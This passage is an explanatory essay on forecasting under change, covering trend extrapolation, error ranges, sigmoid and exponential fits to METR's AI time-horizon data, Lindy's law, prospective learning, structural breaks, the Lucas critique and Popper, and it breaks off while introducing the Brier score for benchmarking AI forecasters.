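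Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, asked why the original network had failed. One cause was the way it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an arbitrary code, so the network had to learn from scratch that neighbouring bins are close together, and it learned this badly. Liu and colleagues used plain coordinates instead and added noise during training, so that small errors did not pile up. Then they varied how many past positions the network could see:

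| Past positions available | How well its activity encodes the force | How well it encodes the shape of the ellipse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network computed forces, as Newton did, when it was given two positions, but when it was given a hundred, it fitted an ellipse to the whole path and continued it, as Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. Two positions are enough only because gravity had the same strength in every simulated system. If the star's mass varied, as it did in the original experiment, the network would need at least three.

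The network that fitted ellipses made the better forecasts. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its use of many points, which makes it less sensitive to errors in any one of them. So a forecaster can do better without modeling the mechanism, at least for planets that keep to their orbits.

Liu and colleagues speculate that the order would reverse in unfamiliar situations, but they didn't test this. It is plausible for some changes, because knowing a mechanism protects a forecast when circumstances change, provided the mechanism itself stays the same. If a collision knocked a planet onto a new path, a network that fits one ellipse to all the positions would go wrong because the earlier ones belong to the old path. A force-based network, which uses the last two positions, would be right again after two new readings. But if gravity became weaker, the force-based network would go wrong too,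 because it has the old strength of gravity built into it.

### Can a machine look forward?

Felin and Holweg (2024) argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that AI is "largely backward-looking and imitative", because it works out what is probable from existing data, whereas people form theories about things that don't yet exist and act on them. In one comparison, they estimate that a child hears about 36.5 million words in its first five years, while the training data of a large language model in early 2024 contained about 13 trillion tokens, roughly 350,000 times as many. They conclude that children and language models learn differently.

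Felin and Holweg's main example is the aeroplane. In 1900 the record of powered flight consisted of failures, and a forecaster relying on it would have predicted another failure. The Wright brothers believed otherwise. When their gliders produced less lift than other people's figures implied, they built a wind tunnel and made their own measurements. Felin and Holweg call a belief that goes beyond the existing evidence a data–belief asymmetry, and they think such beliefs lead people to run experiments that produce new data.

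The Wrights' example shows that a theory can guide a search even when past results suggest it will fail. It is weaker evidence about forecasting. Many other inventors believed in their flying machines against the evidence, and someone who bet on each of them would have lost nearly every time. The Wrights' belief became a good basis for a forecast only after their tests supported it.

AI models can now run experiments too. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) put them into 22 simulated worlds with invented laws of motion. The models could release test particles anywhere, observe their motion and revise their hypotheses over several rounds. To pass, a model had to predict new trajectories accurately and explain the law in words. The best of the eleven models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 26 per cent of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them when given five. It did better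 with experiments it chose itself than with random ones. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that such systems only imitate, since the laws were made up for the test, although people designed them as variations on familiar physics.

The models did worst in worlds with something hidden, such as invisible matter or an extra dimension. In one failed attempt, the model measured at too few different times and missed that the force changed over time. GPT-5.5 predicted trajectories most accurately, yet passed only 36 per cent of the worlds in five attempts. After the fourth round, its predictions kept improving but its explanations did not. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as settling on a law early and then adjusting the numbers in it. They also cite Martiño Ríos-García and colleagues' analysis of AI agents in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent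 of the records of their reasoning and revised their views after a refutation in only 26 per cent. That is poor science by Popper's standard, even though some of the agents reached the right answer.

*Can AI Do Strategy?*, the 2026 introduction to a special issue of the journal that published Felin and Holweg, accepts that current AI is weak at reasoning about causes, but leaves open, as an empirical question, whether AI needs such reasoning to perform well. It also separates forecasts of what will happen if things continue as they are from forecasts of what will happen if somebody intervenes. For example, a delivery company may notice that customers with discount coupons order more. It can use that pattern to predict next month's orders without knowing the reason for it, as long as it keeps handing out coupons in the same way. But if many of those customers would have ordered anyway, sending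 coupons to everyone will bring in far fewer extra orders than the pattern suggests. The company could measure the coupons' effect by sending them to a random selection of customers and comparing their orders with everyone else's. It could then reliably forecast that coupon's effect on similar customers, still without knowing why anyone orders, but it would have no data on kinds of discount it had never tried.

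## What model is hidden in extending a trend?

Like the delivery company with its coupons, people who extend a line on a chart rely on something staying the same, often without working out what it is. Suppose a quantity measured once a year is 100, 110, 121, 133.1 and then 146.4. Here are four ways to continue the series, each holding something different constant.

| What stays constant | Next year | In 6 years | In 20 years |
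| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The level | 146 | 146 | 146 |
| The rate at which growth fades | 158 | 194 | 213 |
| The yearly increase | 158 | 216 | 378 |
| The growth rate | 161 | 259 | 985 |

In the fading-growth forecast, growth shrinks by a fifth each year, from 10 per cent to 7.9, then 6.3 and so on, and the quantity levels off at about 214. (The fifth applies to the slope on a logarithmic chart, where steady growth makes a straight line.) The constant-increase forecast adds the average increase so far, 11.6 a year, and reaches 216 after six years. Using the latest increase, 13.3, would give 226, so people who agree to hold the increase constant can still make different forecasts.

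Even a forecast of no change, which seems to assume the least, requires growth to stop at once after four years at 10 per cent. Constant growth is the only one of the four rules that fits the record exactly, but growth could still start fading now. Next year's figure may not settle this either. A figure of 158 would fit both fading growth and a constant increase, even though their forecasts are 165 apart by year 20.

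### How far off might the forecast be?

The error range also depends on the model. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compares two versions of Moore's law. The law originally described the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years. In the paper's more general form, the cost of a technology falls by a similar percentage every year, so the logarithm of the cost follows a straight line.

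If that line is fixed, each year's cost lies above or below it by a random amount that has no effect on the following year. Forecast errors then stay about the same size however far ahead one looks, apart from the error in estimating the line. In the other version, a random walk with drift, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by an average amount, called the drift, plus a random shock. Each shock has a permanent effect. The forecaster therefore starts from the latest value instead of the line and adds the drift once for each year ahead.

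Suppose the shocks are independent with variance σ², and the forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes. A forecast h years ahead has two sources of error:

1. The h new shocks add up, which contributes hσ².
2. The estimated drift has a variance of σ²/m. The forecast multiplies any mistake in the drift by h, which multiplies the variance by h² and contributes h²σ²/m.

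The total variance is

σ²(h + h²/m)

With 33 past changes and a forecast 20 years ahead, this is about 32σ², so the typical error is 5.7 times the size of a typical shock. A fixed line fitted to the same 34 costs would have a typical error of only 1.2 times the usual scatter around the line. Someone who wrongly assumes a fixed line will therefore be much too confident about distant dates.

Neither range allows for the model being wrong. In the series above, growth was 10 per cent every year, so the estimate of σ is zero and the formula gives the forecast of 259 a margin of error of zero.

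Farmer and Lafond tested the random walk on historical costs of products such as transistors, polystyrene, beer and solar panels. They collected 66 series and kept the 53 with a statistically significant fall in cost. For each past date, they used only the latest six years of costs to forecast up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice the implied size. Farmer and Lafond accounted for this by letting 63 per cent of each year's shock appear again the following year. They chose that percentage to make the sizes match, so how the errors grew is better evidence for the model than how large they were. When they estimated the share that carried over directly from the cost series, it averaged only 25 per cent, too low to explain the errors. Longer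 histories gave better forecasts, at least up to 16 yearly changes, which suggests that the rates of improvement were fairly stable. At the longest horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

This is good evidence that constant growth is a reasonable default for technologies that are getting cheaper, but a forecaster in 1970 wouldn't have known which ones those would be. Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 series using the whole record, including the years they then forecast, and dropped 13 others, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Some of the series they kept contain structural breaks (changes in the process itself), and the measured errors include the effects of these breaks.

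The price of solar panels had fallen by about 10 per cent a year since 1980, and the forecast gave a 5 per cent chance that the price in 2030 would be at least as high as in 2013. If the shocks were independent and the other numbers stayed the same, the chance would be about 1 per cent.

Costs may also depend on something other than the date. An experience curve ties them to the number of units ever produced, for instance with a 20 per cent fall in cost at each doubling. If total production doubles every two years, an experience curve and a time trend both forecast a 20 per cent fall every two years, and the record can't separate them. If production then starts taking four years to double, the experience curve puts the next 20 per cent fall four years away, while the time trend still puts it two years away. Farmer and Lafond cite an earlier comparison, on similar data, in which the two methods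 roughly tied. Farmer's group later developed error ranges for experience curves as well, in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*

### Curves that were supposed to flatten

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, collects three cases in which forecasters expected a trend to flatten but it continued. Sigmoids are S-shaped curves that start like exponential growth and then level off. Alexander accepts that every exponential trend must end, as an epidemic does when it runs out of people to infect, but he doesn't think the end is likely to come just when someone is analysing the trend.

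For example, Alexander says the United Nations repeatedly projected that birth rates would level off in countries where they kept falling. He adds that South Korea's may finally have levelled off in 2025, while Colombia's and Chile's were still declining.

Solar power is another example. According to Alexander, the International Energy Agency's yearly *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly projected that new installations would level off, but they kept growing at the same rate. This is the difference between a constant yearly increase in total capacity and a constant growth rate. The agency presents its projections as scenarios that depend on government policy, not as forecasts. But a scenario with unchanged policy also holds something constant, and governments kept adding support for solar power.

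Alexander puts a curve fitted to AI progress first. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their "time horizon". *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the time a human expert takes to do tasks that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. Most of the tasks involve programming. METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

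In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, and this kind of sigmoid is at half its final height when it is steepest. METR's estimates for leading models released around then were 94 and 109 minutes, so the curve must level off at roughly 200 minutes.

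In December 2025, several weeks before the paper appeared, METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't among the 15 models, at 289 minutes, with an uncertainty range of 110 to 1,268 minutes. The estimate for the next Claude model, Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its range as 5.3 to 66 hours, so even the low end is above 200 minutes. By November 2026, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

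So the simple sigmoid failed almost at once. But Alexander's summary is a little unfair to Ge and colleagues, who wrote that they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are rather than make a rigorous forecast, and who called continued exponential growth plausible. They also proposed a more complex model, which multiplies separate sigmoids for basic abilities and reasoning abilities. It stays close to METR's trend until July 2026 and then levels off, so the November figures are evidence against it too. The conference version of the paper had a firmer title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

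The result depended heavily on how they measured errors. Ge and colleagues fitted the sigmoid by minimising squared errors in minutes, so the fit depends mostly on the few recent models with long horizons. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an error by a factor of two counts the same at any length. Each curve looks better by its own measure, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing them in minutes isn't fair.

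METR objects to fitting any sigmoid because its early part looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to very different ceilings. For example, a sigmoid that levels off at 1,000 can match the series 100, 110, 121, 133.1, 146.4 to within 0.4 at every point, and one that levels off at 500 can match it to within 0.8. If the measurements were off by 1 per cent, nobody could tell either curve from growth that never stops.

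### Trends that did stop

Forecasts that extend a trend have also failed. Alexander's own example is the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine but has stayed at about 3,500 kilometres an hour since 1976.

Processor speeds are a more extreme case. A desktop processor ran at about 100 megahertz in 1994 and 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, doubling roughly every two years. Another 20 years of that growth would have given nearly 4,000 gigahertz, but faster chips overheated, and the fastest desktop processors of 2024 ran at about 6 gigahertz. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing much as before, so somebody who extended both trends in 2004 would have been about right on transistors but predicted a speed more than 600 times too high.

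Some people also expected AI to speed up more than it did. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonably good arguments that models might reach a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. The actual figure was a little over two hours. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, had models passing 85 per cent of a set of programming tests by the end of that August. Real models had reached 75 per cent, as Aaron Staley noted in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025). The scenario's curve for time horizons grew faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. Such a curve can follow a rule that shortens each doubling time by the same percentage. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, so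 the rule must fail before then.

People can find striking cases for or against extending a trend, and which cases they collect mostly depends on who is collecting. Farmer and Lafond's test is better evidence because they counted the successes and failures across all their series. The assumption of constant growth did fairly well.

The blogger Matt Runchey, in a reply to Alexander called *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, complains that METR never said in advance what would make it abandon its exponential trend instead of adjusting the doubling time. He prefers a model that the physicist Didier Sornette developed for financial bubbles, which gives a range of dates for the trend to break and fails if the trend continues past them. The model has seven adjustable numbers, and Runchey concedes that METR's record is too short to estimate them. His complaint is fair against a bare trend line, but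 a forecaster who adds error ranges like Farmer and Lafond's does make a commitment in advance, because repeated results outside the ranges would count against the model.

### Does a trend last as long again?

Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what drives it. For people who don't, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process will continue for about as long as it has continued already. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a similar argument in 1993. Alexander dates the current growth in AI from 2019, so after seven years the rule gives it another seven, with a 22 per cent chance that it ends within two. That figure comes from a short calculation:

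1. Suppose we come across the trend at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has passed, u, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.
2. If T years have passed, the trend will last T/u years in total. It lasts at least t more years if T/u is at least T + t, which means that u is at most T/(T + t).
3. Since every value of u is equally likely, the probability of this is T/(T + t).

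With T = 7 and t = 2, the trend has a 7/9 probability of lasting two more years and a 2/9 probability, or 22 per cent, of ending sooner.

The median remaining time is T, because the probability of lasting at least another T is T/(T + T), or a half. The mean is infinite, because it is the total of T/(T + t) over all future times t, and T/(T + t) shrinks too slowly for that total to be finite. So it's misleading to say, as Alexander does at one point, that a process lasts as long again "on average". The rule is also extremely vague, since for a seven-year trend the middle 95 per cent of the distribution runs from about nine weeks to 273 years.

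Alexander notes that the 22 per cent assumes a Pareto distribution, and wonders what that would even mean for AI. In this family of distributions, the probability of lasting t more years is

[T/(T + t)]ᵃ

and the random-moment argument gives a = 1. If a = 2, the mean remaining time is exactly T, so the trend really does last as long again on average. But the median is then only 2.9 years, and the chance of the trend ending within two years is 40 per cent. The choice between 22 and 40 per cent depends on a number that nobody has measured for AI.

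The counting rule for ones and zeros leads to nearly the same formula. After n ones in a row, it gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + t + 1) that the next t symbols will all be ones. Lindy's law therefore suits a forecaster who thinks that a trend has the same chance of ending each year, starts with no idea what that chance is, and grows more confident in the trend the longer it lasts. Russell's chicken, after 1,000 mornings, would expect to be fed for about another 1,000. The law doesn't suit people because their chance of dying rises with age, so a woman of 90 should not expect to reach 180. It doesn't suit radioactive atoms either, because physicists already know their chance of decaying, and an atom that has survived long is no less likely to decay.

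The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful, since people tend to study a trend once it has become striking. The answer also depends on when we say the trend began. If AI progress sped up in 2024 and we count that as a new trend, it is two years old, and its chance of ending within two more years is 50 per cent.

### Which trend should one extend?

METR's data support several starting dates. In January 2026, METR revised its task set and published doubling times for three periods (METR, 2026). The right-hand column uses each doubling time to project one year ahead from Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 and has a revised estimate of 320 minutes.

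| Period | Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours |

Faisal reports a working week for November 2026, which is closest to 37 hours, though METR had changed its tasks again by then. Changing the tasks can itself alter the trend. The January revision, for example, cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

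Cotra had faced this choice that same January, when forecasting the longest horizon at the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. Cotra raised the guess to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and put the 80th percentile at about 40. By March, Cotra thought these figures were much too low.

A long period gives a more precise growth rate if the rate has been constant, because a larger m shrinks the h²/m term, but a short period is better if the rate has changed. Farmer and Lafond's results favour long periods for the costs of technologies, but for AI in 2026 the full record gave a forecast that was too low by half. Knowing why growth sped up would help in choosing the period. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* estimates recent growth at tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and suggests that the faster pace may be temporary because part of it could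 come from letting models do more computation on each task. If so, the old rate may be the better guide for later years even though it did badly in 2026.

The scale on which the trend looks straight is also a choice. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 models' results on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizon of leading models rose from 3.5 minutes to 60 between March 2023 and February 2025, so part of the apparent speed-up may come from passing through the range where progress is easier. That can't explain all of the speed-up, because the rise from 60 minutes to 320 took only nine more months.

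People also disagree about what to measure. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on the tasks AI does inside those companies. For the same models at an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations imply.

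This is a strong reason not to treat METR's figures as a forecast of what AI will do in an office. It doesn't show that the trend in METR's own tests has stopped, and METR warns that models do worse on messier work. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, included tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A company deciding how much of its work to hand over to AI needs a series like the one Naam uses, but a few months of data is far too little to tell a constant increase from a constant growth rate.

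Measures that used to move together can also diverge. OpenAI's figures for perplexity, another form of log loss per token, have recently improved faster than their earlier trend, while two capability indices have stayed on theirs. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs. Until someone tests this, forecasters will expect capability gains to speed up if they extend the perplexity trend, but not if they extend the indices.

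## Can a forecaster learn how the world changes?

To extend a trend, a forecaster has to assume that something stays constant. If the world changes in a regular way, the forecaster can try to learn the pattern of the changes and assume only that this pattern stays the same.

Suppose a machine shows a positive or negative number and then lights a red or green lamp. For the first ten rounds, positive numbers bring green and negative numbers bring red. After that, the rule reverses, and it keeps reversing every ten rounds. The table gives the long-run error rates of three programs that predict the lamp's color, first with this cycle and then after the machine switches to reversing every twelve rounds.

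| Program | Reversal every ten rounds | Reversal every twelve rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fits one rule to all past rounds | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| Copies the rule from the latest round | 1 in 10 | 1 in 12 |
| Has learned the ten-round cycle | none | 1 in 2 |

Fitting one rule to the whole record can't beat chance, because positive numbers have brought green as often as red. Copying the latest round fails only in the first round after each reversal. The program that has learned the cycle makes no errors until the cycle changes. It then gets two rounds wrong at the first late reversal, four at the next and six at the one after. Unless it learns the new cycle, it ends up doing no better than chance.

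Copying needs to see each lamp before predicting the next, a weakness the table doesn't show. If it had to forecast the next thousand rounds in advance, it would apply today's rule to all of them and be wrong half the time.

### A rule for every future date

De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective Learning*, set out a theory of forecasting far ahead when the right rule keeps changing. They define the task as follows:

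1. The data come from a process whose probabilities may change over time. Each step s has an input xₛ (here the number) and an answer yₛ (the lamp).
2. At time t, the learner takes all the data so far and outputs an endless sequence of predictors, hₜ₊₁, hₜ₊₂ and so on, one for each later date.
3. The learner's loss is its error rate over all those later dates, which is the value that (errors in the next τ steps) / τ approaches as τ grows. Its risk is the expected value of this loss, given the data so far.

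A set of processes is strongly learnable if some learner, given enough data, gets its risk as close as you like to the lowest possible risk, with as high a probability as you like. It is weakly learnable if some learner reliably beats chance.

De Silva and colleagues prove that picking the single predictor with the fewest errors on past data can fail completely. Suppose the answers reverse at every step. A predictor that is wrong on a fraction r of the odd steps is then wrong on a fraction 1 − r of the even ones, so its overall error rate is (r + 1 − r)/2 = 1/2. This holds for every r, so neither more data nor a bigger network helps.

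A single rule can do better if the alternating tasks have something in common. An earlier paper from the Future Learning Collective, also titled *Prospective Learning* (2022), simulated two tasks that alternated every 500 steps. When one task was the reverse of the other, a learner fitted to all past data learned one and failed at the other. When one of the two measurements meant the same thing in both tasks, the same kind of learner found a rule that did better than chance on both.

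As a remedy, De Silva and colleagues propose giving the predictor the date as an extra input. One network can then apply a different rule at each date, and ordinary training on past errors can find a rule that alternates. They encoded the date as the heights of 50 waves that repeat every 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 50 steps. One of these repeats every 20 steps, so it is positive for about ten rounds and negative for the next ten, as the lamp machine requires.

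Researchers trained networks on the early part of long simulated sequences and tested them on the rest. In a simple problem whose correct answers reversed every 20 steps, guessing gives an error rate of 50 per cent, and the network that was given the date reached zero. They also used handwritten digits and small photographs, cycling through four sets of classes and changing the set every ten steps. Guessing gives an error rate of 74.2 per cent on these tasks. The network with the date improved steeply, its error falling towards the lowest possible level, while methods without the date did far worse. The comparison puts those methods at a disadvantage, because some are designed to keep adapting, but the scoring applied each one's latest rule, unchanged, to the whole future.

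Bai, Shuai and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective Learning in Retrospect*, tested networks on a rule that reverses every ten steps. A network given the date reached the lowest possible error after about 250 examples if it could go over them repeatedly, but needed nearly ten times as many if it saw each one only once. On a second problem, where the dividing line between the two answers moved steadily in one direction, encoding the date as powers (t, t², t³ and so on) worked best. That encoding failed on the reversing rule, for which encoding the date as waves worked best. So the network learned the details of the change from the data, but a person had to choose an encoding that suited that kind of change.

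De Silva and colleagues also prove that, for any finite set of processes, minimising past errors over sequences of predictors achieves strong learning under two conditions. The candidate sequences must eventually include some that are close to the best possible, and the past error rates of all the candidates must approach their future error rates. The second condition is an assumption that the future resembles the past, applied to whole sequences of predictors instead of single predictors.

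Getting "enough data" can also mean waiting until after the change the forecaster wanted to predict. Suppose one process reverses every ten steps forever, and another does so for a million steps and then switches to every twelve. The theorem covers both, but they are identical for the first million steps, so a learner needs more data than that to tell them apart.

Even someone who knows exactly how the world changes may be unable to forecast the distant future. De Silva and colleagues give the example of a sequence of ones and zeros in which each symbol differs from the one before it nine times out of ten. The best forecast of the next symbol is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The error rate rises to about 45 per cent ten steps ahead, and to nearly 50 per cent for the distant future.

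### After the average shifts

Many changes in an economy follow no known cycle. In the late 1990s the economists Michael Clements and David Hendry studied how structural breaks affect forecasts, and found that a common and sensible type of model handles them badly.

Suppose the kettle seller fits a model to ten years of sales. In the model, sales average 100 a month, and when they stray from that average, half the gap closes the next month. The forecast is therefore halfway between last month's sales and 100. Then a supermarket starts selling kettles, and the shop's sales now return to an average of 20 instead of 100. The table leaves out random variation.

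| Month after the change | Sales | Fitted model | Same as last month | Half of last month's change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 30 | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| 4 | 25 | 65 | 30 | 25 |

The fitted model's forecast is 40 too high every month, because the model keeps forecasting a return to 100. If a fraction ρ of any gap remains after one month, the error in a forecast h months ahead is

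(1 − ρʰ) × (new average − old average)

When ρ is 0.5, forecasts three months ahead are 70 too high. The model described the ten years correctly, so fitting them more closely would not have helped. The crude forecast that next month's sales will equal this month's has errors of 40, 20, 10 and 5.

The right-hand column adds half of the latest change to the latest sales figure. This keeps the model's estimate of the speed of adjustment and drops its estimate of the average. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, reports that changing models in this way can dramatically improve their forecasts after a shift. Several such changes turn the model into a naive forecast that is often hard to beat.

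When averages don't shift, these forecasts are less accurate than the fitted model. The typical error of the no-change forecast would be about 15 per cent larger, and that of the right-hand column about 41 per cent larger. Whether the extra error is worth accepting depends on how often and how far averages shift, which also has to be forecast. The no-change forecast also relies on an assumption, but only that sales stay the same for a month at a time.

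Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, concludes that unless a model matches the economy exactly, a forecast that uses none of the real causes can beat one that uses the best available information about them. A failed forecast also doesn't necessarily refute the theory behind it. In *New Approaches in Economic Forecasting*, Hendry imagines a rocket due to land on the moon on 4 July, which a meteor knocks off course. The forecast is badly wrong, but the failure doesn't count against Newton's theory of gravitation. Blaming the meteor is reasonable because Newton's theory has passed many other tests. But if an economist blamed every failed forecast on an unexpected shock, no evidence could count against the model.

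### People who respond to policy

The delivery company that measured the effect of its coupons could still mispredict their effect if it started sending them every Friday. Customers would learn to wait for Friday, and the coupons would bring in fewer extra orders than the experiment suggested. The American economist Robert Lucas made this kind of objection to economic policy in 1976, and economists call it the Lucas critique.

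People decide what to buy, make and save partly by what they expect the government to do. A statistical relation, such as the one between inflation and unemployment, reflects decisions people made under the policies of the time. A new policy changes their expectations and therefore their decisions, so the old relation may fail. In the 1960s, it seemed from past data that a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Critics answered that inflation increases employment only while it surprises people. In the 1970s, many countries had both high inflation and high unemployment, though economists disagree about how much of this the critics' argument explains.

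Lucas thought the problem mattered only occasionally for short-term forecasts but was fundamental when comparing policies. A common response is to model people's aims and how they form expectations, and to hold those constant while the policy changes. This is more plausible than holding the old relation constant, but it still requires assuming that something stays the same.

Hendry argues that forecasts usually fail because averages shift rather than because people react differently. He simulated two quantities that influence each other over 120 periods. Halfway through, he reversed the sign of nearly every influence but kept the averages the same. A standard test for change, applied at the right date, detected the reversal in less than a quarter of 1,000 runs. He adds that sensible people who can't foresee shifts would use simple, adaptable forecasting rules, which don't usually vary with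 policy, so the critique would not apply to them.

The simulation is good evidence about what ruins forecasts, but it is also a reason to take Lucas seriously. A government would use those same influences to predict the effects of a new policy. Hendry acknowledges that the influences can reverse without anyone noticing, and the policy advice would then be misleading.

Machine learning has the same difficulty. Once a spam filter is in use, spammers change their behaviour to get past it, as Bai, Acharyya and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimal Control of the Future via Prospective Learning with Control*. The paper extends prospective learning to programs whose actions affect what happens to them next. In its experiment, a simulated forager moves along a track of seven squares, and food appears at two of them on a fixed timetable. The forager has to leave one food square in time to reach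 the other, so the experiment tests planning in a changing world. But it doesn't test planning in a world that adapts to the program, as spammers adapt to a filter, because the food keeps to its timetable whatever the forager does.

### Predicting what people will discover

Karl Popper argued that one kind of change is beyond any forecaster. The blog post *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* quotes the argument from his 1957 book *The Poverty of Historicism*. In outline:

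1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper thought step 2 was convincing by itself, since if knowledge grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". That seems right about the content of a discovery, because anyone who could have explained in 1900 how a transistor works would already have made the discovery.

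But a forecast doesn't have to say what will be discovered. Farmer and Lafond could forecast the price of solar panels without knowing which inventions would lower it. Popper himself accepted forecasts of what will happen under stated conditions, and ruled out predicting history only as far as new knowledge may affect it. His argument still identifies a weakness in long-range forecasts based on trends, since a discovery that nobody has thought of can end a trend without any sign of it in the past data.

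The post defends Popper against Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Daniel objected that people sensibly act on climate forecasts for 2100, and that forecasts about advanced AI differ from these only in degree. The post replies that climate forecasts use physical laws, which hold everywhere and always, while AI forecasts use trends, which eventually stop.

The distinction is useful, but climate forecasts involve both kinds of forecast. Physics gives a range for how much the planet will warm if people emit a certain amount of carbon dioxide, which is the conditional kind that Popper allowed. But how much they will emit by 2100 depends partly on things nobody has invented yet.

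### Does the law of change stay the same?

Suppose the lamp machine also changes the length of its cycle after every ten reversals. With cycles of around ten rounds, a record of 1,000 rounds contains about 100 reversals, ten changes in cycle length, and perhaps one change in how the length changes. A forecaster can learn a pattern from 100 reversals and possibly from ten changes in length, but not from a single case. A forecaster who keeps looking for the law behind each change therefore runs out of data and has to assume that the last law they found will continue to hold.

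In a 1911 lecture, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré asked whether the laws of nature evolve. He imagined a world whose parts always share the same temperature, which slowly falls. Its inhabitants would never find one thing hotter than another, so they would have no concept of temperature, and their physicists would find the laws of nature changing over the centuries. A visitor with a thermometer would say that the same laws, which included temperature, had held throughout. Poincaré concluded that scientists can always keep believing in unchanging laws, because they would give up a law only for a more general one that covers the change.

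This is a good description of how scientists work, but it means that no observation could count against the belief. Some unchanging law will fit the emeralds first examined after Goodman's date whether they turn out green or blue, so the belief doesn't help in choosing between forecasts.

The forum post *Dissolving the Problem of Induction* quotes a more practical formula that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave in 2008. He expects things to go on as before at "the simplest and most stable level of organization I can identify". That means relying on the lamp machine's ten-round cycle rather than its current colours, and on the calendar adding one each year rather than on the year's first two digits. He trusts the formula because it has usually worked before. He admits that this is circular, but thinks circularity is acceptable when people use their reasoning to examine that same reasoning.

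The formula is good advice because it discourages people from extending whichever pattern is easiest to see, but as an answer to Hume it only restates the assumption he questioned. "Stable" can mean that something has not changed so far, which the record can show, or that it will not change, which is what Hume asked about. A commenter on the post makes the same objection. If two patterns have been equally stable, as green and grue have, only the formula's "simplest" criterion can distinguish them, and which pattern is simplest depends on the language used to describe them.

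The restated assumption survives the failure of any particular pattern, but relying on a deeper pattern isn't always safer. The ten-round cycle was the simplest stable pattern in the machine's record. If the cycle changes to twelve rounds halfway through 10,000 rounds, the program that relies on the ten-round cycle makes about 2,500 errors, while the one that copies the latest round makes about 917. A forecaster who can't tell which program to trust can apply the expert-advice method to both. The total loss is then at most 59 more than the better program's, although the method doesn't show which program will be right in the next round.

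## Do AI systems trained on past data forecast real events?

In a made-up case like the lamp machine, we can work out every program's errors because we know when the rule reverses. With real events, we have to collect forecasts and wait for the outcomes. Researchers now do this with language models, whose training compresses text written before some cutoff date. That text can't include the result of a later election.

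Tests on past events give results at once, but information about the outcomes tends to leak in. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, describe several ways this happens. The model may have read the outcome during training. A web search may find a page updated later, or rank an old page highly because later events made it prominent. Questions can also contain the answer. In one collection written from news reports, over 40 per cent of the selected questions did before editing. Screening can distort a test too. Another project's filter, which had access to the answers, hid a genuine forecast of an award nomination because it matched the outcome. Unresolved questions avoid these problems because their outcomes don't exist yet.

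The usual measure is the Brier score, the average over all questions of

(p − y)²

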